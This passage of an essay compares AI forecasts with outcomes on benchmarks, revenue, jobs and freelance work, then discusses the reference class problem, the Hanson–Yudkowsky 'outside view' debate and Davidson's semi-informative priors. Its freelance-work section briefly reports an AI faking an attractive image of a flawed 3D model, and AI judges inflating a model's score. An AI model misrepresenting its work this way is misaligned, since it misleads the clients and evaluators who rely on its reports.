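The survey's definition of "feasible" makes the miss slightly larger. In the 2023 edition, a task counted as feasible once a well-funded laboratory that chose to could build a system for it in less than a year. By that definition, the task was already feasible some time before AI solved it in September 2026.

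Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, these researchers' median date for machines doing every task moved by only a year. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, it moved from 2060 to 2047. Their dates for specific tasks changed much less over the same period. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 were forecast earlier and 11 later, for an average shift of one year.

LEAP's experts expected more from AI in mathematics, but they too were surprised. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts and 58 superforecasters between August 18 and September 15, 2025. It asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. The experts' median answer was 60%. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

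A 60% forecast for something that happens is reasonable. The timing is surprising, because it happened about a year after the survey rather than closer to 2040. If the yearly chance of a solution had been constant, a 60% chance over about 15 years would imply about 6% in the first year. Experts who expected AI to improve at mathematics over time should have put the first-year chance even lower.

Todd had given the event a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because having new ideas might be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

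### How many separate surprises?

AI beat most forecasts on at least eight of the measures in these studies: MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, the olympiad, FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's time horizon and the Millennium Prize problems. Six of the eight involve mathematics or programming, and the other two are written tests of knowledge and reading. All the results came within about five years, mostly from large language models or systems built on them. On the altered-picture test, which required something quite different, AI improved more slowly than forecast.

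A single new model often surprised forecasters on several questions at once. GPT-4 set the 2023 record on MMLU, and a version of it with further training set the record on MATH. FrontierMath had a similar jump at the end of 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the result. People who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. Whether a forecaster seemed to underestimate progress could therefore depend on whether they answered before or after the news about one model.

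How surprising the four AI results in the 2022 tournament were depends on how closely they were linked. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' would imply about 1 in 500. Even four independent results with a 50% chance each would all happen only 1 time in 16. But if one thing, such as how quickly language models improved, decided all four, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 1 in 43 for superforecasters and 1 in 12 for experts. The right figure for each group is probably between these extremes, since the tests share a cause but do not measure exactly the same ability.

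Todd's errors also shared a cause, since his doubt that the speed-up since 2024 would last lowered his forecasts on several measures. One wrong assumption about the pace of AI can make a forecaster get ten questions wrong, and ten more questions of the same kind would mostly show the same mistake again.

The groups of forecasters are also not fully separate. Most superforecasters in both the tournament and LEAP qualified through the same American government forecasting contests. At least one person took part in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament, and some tournament participants had read Steinhardt's results. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that the field has too few settled forecasts to check calibration. Counting every question in these studies as a separate test would greatly overstate the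 amount of evidence.

Results in other subjects would help more, and forecasting provides one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a 2025 disagreement about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. An analysis in July 2026 suggested that AI had matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on September 5 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants.

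Silver's forecast was far too slow and Cowen's was about right. The Metaculus Cup included questions very different from competition mathematics, such as whether governments would restrict data centres. But the winning systems use the same large language models as the rest of the field, and much of their improvement came from companies spending heavily to make those models larger.

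## Have AI's effects outrun forecasts as its test scores have?

Most of the AI forecasts scored so far were about test scores. The best way to learn whether forecasters also underestimate AI's effects is to have the same people forecast both. AI Digest, a website about AI trends, did this in a survey that opened in late 2024, asking 421 people to forecast test scores and effects through the end of 2025.

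Epoch AI, which helped analyse the answers, describes the respondents as fairly junior and says they expected very fast progress. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Measure | Level when forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual change as a share of forecast change |
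|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
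| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The revenue figures are annualised, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The starting levels for the first three tests include the results of OpenAI's o3 model, which came out after some people had answered.

Apart from Cybench, the median forecasts of test scores were fairly close. The largest proportional errors were on the two effects, revenue and public concern. Revenue grew more than twice as much as forecast, while public concern hardly rose, which was less than forecast.

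Some of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure. AI Digest's baseline of $4.7 billion used an August 2024 number for OpenAI, but the actual total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct baseline. The old figure accounts for roughly half of the error in proportional terms. The rest came from unexpectedly fast growth, as revenue rose 4.8-fold.

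Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made similar errors. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated progress on nearly every test but predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. She notes that the conventional wisdom is the reverse, that people underestimate test scores and overestimate usefulness.

AI revenue beat forecasts again in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Cotra's median forecast for December was $110 billion including xAI, so it will probably be too low as well.

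### Why this group was close on FrontierMath

Timing partly explains this, since many respondents already knew o3's score when they answered. Cotra answered about a week before OpenAI announced it, and FrontierMath was the only test on which her forecast was clearly too low.

But Todd and the LEAP panel also knew about o3 when they made their forecasts in 2025, and they still expected much slower progress than occurred. Todd's forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was only eight points above o3's existing score. The median AI Digest respondent expected a rise of 16 points in one year, so that group also expected scores to climb faster.

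Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath than the others did. Across the whole survey, though, those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, by a margin small enough to be chance, so expecting human-level AI soon doesn't explain the group's accuracy. Luck probably helped too, since a median within one point of the outcome is unusual, and the same people's forecasts for Cybench were far off. Some of them had judged Cybench by how hard it looked instead of extending the trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

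### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, also combined predictions about capability with ones about money and public opinion. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 by pace, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. They averaged across categories to get an overall estimate of about 0.65. The average across individual predictions was 0.75, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they thought gave that subject too much weight.

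| Measure | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

As in the AI Digest survey, revenue exceeded the forecast and the SWE-bench Verified score fell short of it. In a later comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario.

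Progress at a pace below 1, meaning slower than an aggressive scenario, can still be faster than most people forecast. Suppose most people expect a milestone to take three years, the scenario gives it one year, and the milestone actually takes 18 months. It has arrived in half the time most people expected, but at two-thirds of the scenario's pace.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70–90% in August. They had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so the change from 65% is not a clean measure of acceleration. Their biggest error was again in predicting public attention, which had not risen at all in the poll they used. A commenter on the update points out that public attention does not affect how fast AI improves. Leaving that measure out would raise the estimated pace.

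In November the same group found that events were ahead of the scenario on one measure, how much AI speeds up AI progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% in their most aggressive model. The estimate is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

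### Jobs, output and adoption

Bold forecasts about jobs have overestimated how quickly AI would replace workers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an August article reporting that AI has changed radiologists' jobs without replacing them. It also describes Meta's abandoned plan to cut some teams by 60% and rely on AI agents.

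There are signs that AI has affected young workers. AI Forecast Ledger also lists a Stanford study in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement. Forecasts of mass unemployment by 2026 were therefore wrong, and if AI caused the gap among young workers, so were forecasts of no effect.

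As most forecasters expected, AI has not had a large effect on GDP. This is compatible with the surprise in revenue. The American economy produces more than $30 trillion a year, so $100 billion in AI revenue is about 0.3% of it, and some of that revenue comes from abroad. AI companies' sales could double several times before they made much difference to national output, unless customers gained far more from AI than they paid for it.

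Measured productivity gains have been modest. In a randomised trial by METR, software developers worked more slowly when they could use early-2025 AI tools. A follow-up found that AI made people 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks this estimate is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's technical staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made their coding about four times as fast, but people are poor judges of their own speedup and may have reasons to exaggerate it.

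Estimates of adoption depend heavily on what counts as using AI:

- By mid-2026, more than half of the companies in an index kept by the payments firm Ramp had adopted AI, according to Thoughtworks' *Is AI governance even the right conversation?*
- In a survey by the consultancy PwC, 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used agents, according to Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*.
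- In a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, 37% said AI contributed to their operating profits, according to Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*.

A company can count as having adopted AI when only a few of its employees use it, and employees can use it daily without raising profits. Few people made numerical forecasts that can be compared with measures of adoption, use or profit. *AI 2027* predicted that in 2025 AI personal assistants would struggle to attract users while coding agents began to transform programming, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judge both predictions broadly correct. Coding agents then grew faster than the two had expected. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Anthropic's coding agent had passed $2.5 billion in yearly revenue, up from about $500 million the previous September.

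### Paid freelance work

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure that lies between a test score and an economic effect. They collected 240 projects, including architectural drawings, product designs, animations and data analyses, mostly from freelancers who had already done the work for pay. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

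An AI agent receives the same instructions and files as the freelancer did. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026, the best score was 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave a rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

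So the share of acceptable projects rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, which makes it hard to argue that AI has improved only at tests. This does not mean that AI could replace 41% of freelancers, because the index excludes physical work, work that requires dealing with a client, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. A client also has to identify the projects the AI has failed, which can be difficult even for another AI. When the index's researchers tried AI judges, the judges gave one model a score almost three times too high. In one architecture project, an AI used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a flawed 3D model.

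Epoch AI found a similar gap between doing much of a job and doing it well enough. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tested AI on tasks from his own job. It failed all of them, and he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested newer models on a larger set of the organisation's tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch*, and the best model earned 65% of the available marks. But work can earn partial marks and still have a flaw that makes it unusable. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

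### Why effects might trail capability

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers redesign them. The argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects the effects to take decades, not months or years.

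Electric motors, the standard precedent, went on sale in the 1880s but did not become common in factories until the 1920s, as Understanding AI explains, drawing on a 1990 paper by the economist Paul David. Steam-powered factories drove all their machines from one long shaft. To benefit fully from electricity, owners had to put a motor at each workstation and rearrange the building. Computers followed a similar course. American productivity grew quickly from 1997 to 2004, decades after the first general-purpose microchips.

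The newsletter applies the same idea to a much-quoted finding by MIT researchers that 95% of corporate AI trials fail. That figure was for custom-built business tools, which often did not fit how people worked. Trials based on general models such as ChatGPT succeeded 40% of the time.

Others think that effects follow capability with a much shorter delay and already show up in revenue. Epoch AI notes that a group expecting faster progress than almost anyone still forecast only about half the actual revenue, and suggests that AI may be even more important than people thought. In their August update, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead use revenue to help estimate when AI will automate coding. They found that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold with each 15-point rise in an index of AI capability, about a year's progress. They warn that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how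 much computing power companies devote to customers, and they expect revenue growth to slow.

Both views can explain why Hanania sees rapid improvement but little disruption. They disagree about whether better AI shortens the delay between the two. This has been hard to test so far because capability and revenue have both grown at fairly steady exponential rates. METR thinks AI progress has recently sped up. If it has, and capability is the main limit, revenue growth should speed up soon afterwards. If organisations are the main limit, revenue growth should stay at its old rate or slow down, even as test scores rise faster.

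Comparing industries would help as well. A client can switch from a freelance illustrator to an AI in an afternoon, while a hospital needs regulators, insurers and staff to agree before it changes how it treats patients. If AI does equally well at tasks from both kinds of work, Kapoor and colleagues' view implies that hospitals will lag many years behind in adopting it. If the lag were only one or two years, and shrank as models improved, their view would look much weaker. We could learn little about either industry from AI revenue that came mostly from programmers.

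Even if the evidence clearly supported their view now, that might change. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, makes an exception for a future break in the pattern, such as AI systems rapidly improving their own successors. But he does not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Do companies train for the tests?

The gap could also arise because test scores exaggerate progress. AI companies compete on published scores, and Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise the score on SWE-bench Verified. Hong, Burnham and Bye compare this to teaching a student to pass one exam. A model can then do much better on the test than on similar work outside it. If forecasters predicted real ability and companies raised only the scores, the forecasts would look too slow even if AI's real ability had not exceeded them.

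However, scores on SWE-bench Verified were lower than both the AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* predicted, even though companies were trying hard to raise them. Some respondents had predicted rapid gains because of those efforts, so they may have overestimated their effect.

Test scores can also mislead when nobody has trained AI for the tests, because researchers prefer tasks that a computer can mark. Naam reports that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. The task lengths estimated from general capability scores were 33 and 41 times as long. METR times tasks by how long they take a capable programmer who does not know the project. A specialist might be ten times faster, which would explain part of the gap but still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

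Revenue and new mathematical proofs are useful checks on test scores because companies cannot produce either by training a model on a test's answers. Customers can stop paying for a model that scores well but does not help them, although they may also pay for one that never raises their profits. AI could not have solved the Navier–Stokes problem by memorising a published answer, since there was none.

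The proofs are strong evidence that AI's progress in mathematics is real, but they do not show that AI is equally good at work with no clear test of success. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, which makes mathematics unusually easy to train AI on. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks like these and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers on it, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

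## Which past cases should count as similar to AI?

Past forecasts have erred in different directions. Railway projects finished later than planners expected, energy experts underestimated how fast solar power would get cheaper, and AI researchers erred in both directions before 2021 but have mostly underestimated AI systems' test scores since. Anyone using past errors to correct a new AI forecast has to decide which of these cases it resembles, and that choice can reverse the direction of the correction.

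Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The logician John Venn gave an early example in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis, so whether he should go depends on which statistic he uses. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be English tuberculosis patients in Madeira, but if only three have ever gone there, that is too few to be reliable.

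Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects every informative account of probability, not only Reichenbach's. If probability comes from dividing the possibilities into equally likely cases, the answer depends on how we divide them. If it measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, the answer depends on which evidence we include. People who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief can avoid the problem by accepting any consistent set of beliefs, but then their theory gives no guidance on what to believe.

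Hájek's own solution is to treat every probability as relative to some condition. "The probability that Smith benefits" is incomplete until someone adds "given that he is English" or "given that he has tuberculosis". This removes the question of which probability is the real one, but Hájek concedes that Smith still has to choose one to act on. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for anyone making many predictions at once, such as a hospital with thousands of patients, but cannot solve it for a single case.

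### The candidates

These are the main classes that a forecast of AI could belong to, with the correction that each suggests.

| Class | Errors in the record | Correction for AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| All technology forecasts | Balanced among events that happened, but many never did | Widen, and perhaps move later |
| Computing forecasts | Smaller than for other technologies | Little or none |
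| Technologies with steady cost declines | Experts too slow, trend lines about right | Use the trend instead of experts who expect less |
| Large physical projects | Too fast | Move later |
| AI forecasts before 2021 | Too fast on human-level AI, mixed on narrower tasks | Widen, and perhaps move slightly later |
| AI forecasts since 2021 | Mostly too slow on test scores and revenue, too fast on public concern | Move test scores and revenue earlier |
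| One forecaster's own record | Varies by person | Depends on the person, and on whether they have already adjusted |

The broad classes contain hundreds of forecasts about unrelated inventions. AI forecasts since 2021 resemble today's forecasts more closely, but they are fewer, and a single cause, unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, explains many of their errors.

Narrowing the class makes its average error less certain, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the errors of individual forecasts vary around their class average with a standard deviation of four years. A broad class of 400 loosely related forecasts might hold as much information as 100 independent ones, so its average error would have a standard error of 4/√100, or 0.4 years. A narrow class of eight closely linked forecasts might hold only as much information as two independent ones, for a standard error of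 4/√2, or 2.8 years. Even if the narrow class matches today's forecasts perfectly, it gives a better correction only if the broad class's average is wrong for AI by more than about 2.8 years. Nobody knows in advance how wrong that average is, and the main evidence is the narrow class's own uncertain average.

### Growth transitions and "reference class tennis"

The best-known dispute about reference classes for AI concerned all of human history. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, the economist Hanson (1998) modeled two million years of world output as three periods of steady exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew a few hundredfold in each period, and growth in each new period was about a hundred times as fast as in the one before. Hanson concluded that this pattern "weakly suggests" a new period within a century, in which the economy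 would double in days rather than years.

He later added the evolution of animal brains as an earlier period. By his figures, brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. From this he projected a doubling time of one to two weeks for the next period. Growth sped up by factors of about 150, 270 and 57 in the past transitions, and applying these factors to a 15-year doubling time gives three weeks to three months. With only three factors to average, the result depends heavily on the averaging method.

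Hanson called this an outside view and warned that people would make excuses for treating the next transition as an exception. Yudkowsky objected in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that the evidence for the outside view came from much simpler cases. In one experiment, people who described their Christmas shopping plans in detail expected to finish more than a week early, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days early. Both groups finished about three days early. Japanese students who expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, which they said was usual for them.

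Yudkowsky wrote that predicting when such a student will finish is like drawing another ball from a barrel that has produced many similar balls. The past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. The invention of farming and the arrival of self-improving AI do not resemble each other that closely.

Yudkowsky called disputes over which past cases resemble AI "reference class tennis". One commenter had classed the expectation of an AI transformation with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which the commenter said had never come true. Hanson classed it with the rise of farming and industry. Yudkowsky could class it with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that anyone who expected continuity would look foolish. Each class implied a different future, and whatever happened, someone could say that theirs had been the right one. Yudkowsky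 preferred to reason about causes, even if that supported only vague predictions. In *The Weak Inside View* he contrasted his own forecast of a qualitative speed-up with Hanson's extension of a graph.

Hanson replied that he had engaged with the subject at length and had never tried to end the discussion with one projection. He thought inside and outside views differed only in degree. Inside views use more internal concepts and longer chains of inference than outside views, which rely on surface features that people already know to be useful. He therefore asked how well other people had done when they reasoned with concepts like "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky answered that people often look for a reference class that supports what they already believe and present it as the outside view.

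Yudkowsky's standard excludes Hanson's transitions but not forecasts of AI test scores. Similar people made dozens of these forecasts over a few years, using similar methods. Hanson's request is also fair, because causal arguments have a track record too. Herbert Simon, for example, had causal arguments for his 1957 forecasts.

People can agree on a class of past cases and still disagree about what its history implies. *Phase transitions and AGI* based a forecast on Hanson's transitions. Epoch AI summarises that forecast as an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 21% by 2100. A reply to the forecast pointed out that the economist Michael Kremer had fitted the same long history with a single accelerating curve. In Kremer's model, more people produce more ideas, so growth slowed when population growth did. If AI could replace human labour, growth would start accelerating again without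 the need for a rare transition.

### What "outside view" covers

Stuart Armstrong, who had compiled the old predictions of human-level AI, took a position between the two. In *The Outside View isn’t magic* he treats the outside view as ordinary induction, which people need less once they understand what causes a pattern. His example is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a government rewards schools for test scores, schools will find ways to raise scores without teaching more. Anyone who understands why this happens can also see when the law fails, without arguing about whether central banks belong in the same class as schools. For example, a shoe manufacturer won't distort its sales figures to influence interest rates, because its sales are too small a part of GDP.

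Armstrong distrusted Hanson's growth periods and Kurzweil's similar law because both relied on few data points, which their inventors had chosen, and because the transitions to farming and industry already had separate explanations. A commenter suggested that changes in how innovations spread might connect the two transitions. Armstrong asked whether new documents about the industrial revolution would change anyone's view of the agricultural revolution. The commenter said that enough of them might.

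Armstrong made an exception for human bias, which can link forecasts from different eras. Whether solar power should count as similar to AI therefore depends on why solar forecasters were wrong. They made the same mistake as Todd if they doubted that a steep trend could last, but their errors have little to do with AI if the cause was that their models set minimum costs for solar panels.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the writers of *AI 2027*, argued in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) that people should stop using the phrase. He had heard them apply it to at least eight practices, including deferring to experts and dismissing ideas that sound like science fiction, and he guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He had no objection to most of the practices but thought that the others borrowed credibility from the research on reference classes. He listed more than a dozen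 narrower terms to use instead, including these four:

- Reference class forecasting uses the frequency of outcomes in a set of similar past cases.
- Analogy is looser, with fewer cases or weaker similarities.
- Trend extrapolation extends one measured series.
- Bias correction moves an estimate because people tend to err in a known direction.

Kokotajlo was wary of bias correction when people guessed the size of the correction and ignored biases in the other direction. Someone who takes five years off an AI forecast because "AI keeps surprising people" does both. By Kokotajlo's definitions, Hanson's growth transitions are an analogy, and the advice to trust steady cost declines is trend extrapolation, supported by a reference class of earlier trends.

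In a later review, one reader called Kokotajlo's post reasonable but too absolute. The reader had often found the distinction between inside and outside views helpful, and thought misuse was a poor reason to abandon a term. Kokotajlo found this milder version sensible but stood by his own. Another reader agreed that the label had made Hanson's model sound stronger than it was, but still used "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms.

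### Is AI too unusual for any class?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that there is no adequate reference class for human extinction caused by AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from a huge number of past accidents, but nothing in the past closely resembles extinction by AI, so analysts choose a class by intuition. They treat the difficulty of finding a reference class as a matter of degree, with coin tosses at the easy end and political crises much harder than car accidents.

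Forecasts of AI's capabilities also vary in how many similar past cases they have. A forecast of next year's score on an existing test can be compared with many past scores and forecasts, but no past case closely resembles AI doing all human work.

It helps to compare forecasts instead of events. In 2024 no AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, but people had made many earlier forecasts about milestones AI had not yet reached, and some of those forecasts had already come true or passed their dates. An analyst could have used the errors in those forecasts to correct the researchers' median date of 2054. This does not help with extinction, because nobody would survive to score a correct forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore applies fully to catastrophe, but applies less to a capability the more closely it resembles earlier milestones.

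### Davidson's model

Davidson's 2021 report, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, is the fullest attempt to forecast AI from reference classes. Davidson imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. This person received yearly reports on how much effort had gone into the field and knew that nobody had yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036. Hájek and Hanson reviewed the report.

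The model treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard starting point, puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures and no successes. The rule would have given the founders of the field a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a 91% chance within ten years.

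Davidson replaced the 50% with a much lower first-trial probability, 1/*N*. His update rule is then

chance of success next year = 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

where *v*, the number of "virtual successes", expresses confidence in the starting estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 years of research fail. If *v* is 1, the yearly chance falls to 1/200, but if *v* is 10, it falls only to 1/110. Davidson mostly used 1, because it seemed to give reasonable updates.

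He then needed a value for *N*, and looked for one in four reference classes.

| Class | Evidence | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field tried to build | 11 successes, with a median wait of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Ten that could transform society, of which he expected fewer than 0.5 within ten years | Below 1/100 |
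| Developments that transformed work and society | Two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled each year | About 1/170 |

Mathematics had the best data, but Davidson considered it the least informative class. He considered ambitious technologies the most informative, although his list of them included only fields that succeeded. He tried to allow for the missing failures in the cautious reading. He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300.

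When *v* is 1, the chance of success within the next *k* years, after *n* failed years, is *k*/(*N* − 1 + *n* + *k*). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. A first-trial probability of 1/300 (*N* = 300) gives a chance of 16/379, or 4.2%, for those 16 years. A first-trial probability of 1/1,000 gives 1.5%, and 1/100 gives 8.9%.

Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research, or in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both were growing quickly, so many trials would fit into 16 years, and his central estimates rose to 8% and 15%. After combining the versions and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

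A critic quoted in the discussion of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the model useless because the idea of a "first trial" for AGI made no sense. The reply was that the first-trial probability, and the classes used to set it, largely determined the model's results. That makes the choice of classes even more important, and Davidson admitted that he picked these four because he could get numbers from them. Reviewers suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold and flying to the moon.

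In the comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines*, Davidson gave another reason to reject Laplace's rule. Someone who started with a 20% belief that AGI was impossible, and otherwise used Laplace's rule, would have been more than 90% sure it was impossible by 2020. This is because the rule makes early success so likely that decades of failure become strong evidence that AGI is impossible.

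The model's main weakness for predicting AI is that it doesn't account for how capable AI has become. In the calendar-year version, five more years without AGI reduce the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/369, however much AI improves in that time. Davidson intended the result as a starting point that people would adjust using other evidence. In its review of forecasts, Epoch AI found that models based on broad historical frequencies gave median dates after 2100, while Cotra's model of computing trends gave 2052. The Samotsvety forecasters gave 2043, significantly earlier than their previous forecast. A large reason for the change was their move from outside-view to inside-view models.

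### Why superforecasters were furthest off

Superforecasters typically start with a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases, and then adjust it for the current case. In the 2022 tournament, they gave all four AI results lower probabilities than the domain experts did. Either base rates are a bad starting point for forecasting AI, or the superforecasters used the wrong base rate.

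Most of the forecasters had earned their reputations on political questions with short deadlines. Few governments fall in any given three months, so a forecaster who expects little dramatic change will usually do well. Compared with those questions, an AI winning gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 looks like another dramatic event that probably won't happen. But forecasters in 2022 could also have compared it with recent language tests, on which AI had quickly passed the human benchmark. That took about a year on GLUE, a set of tests from 2018, and less than two years on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. A forecaster who started from those tests would have expected much faster progress on MATH.

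The rest of the tournament also suggests that the problem was the reference class, since the superforecasters matched the domain experts overall and their caution helped them on climate technology. By spring 2026 they expected faster progress on long software tasks than the experts did. If they still start from base rates, they now use different ones. This explanation remains an inference, because we can't tell from a probability which past cases the forecaster had in mind.

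The method was partly at fault, because nothing in it showed that the reference class was wrong. Forecasters needed inside-view knowledge, in this case some understanding of why language models were improving, to see that MATH belonged with earlier language tests rather than with political upheavals or carbon capture. The domain experts had more of this knowledge, though early news of Minerva may also have helped some of them.

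### Testing a class before using it

Three checks make it harder to choose a reference class because it supports a preferred answer. The errors in the class should have the same causes as the errors expected in the new forecast. Whoever defined the class should have done so before knowing whether its forecasts were too high or too low. And a correction calculated only from the class's earlier years should have improved forecasts for its later years.

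| Class | Same causes? | Defined in advance? | Would the correction have worked later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technology forecasts | Some | Yes | Not for AI test scores since 2021 |
| Computing forecasts | Some | Yes | Not for AI test scores since 2021 |
| Technologies with steady cost declines | Yes, if AI forecasters doubt a long trend | Partly, as researchers dropped technologies whose costs had not fallen | Yes, for costs up to 11 years ahead |
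| Large physical projects | Only for companies forecasting their own products | Yes | In Edinburgh, yes, but it was too small |
| AI forecasts before 2021 | Some | Yes for the 2016 survey, no for famous predictions | No, moving forecasts later would have made many worse |
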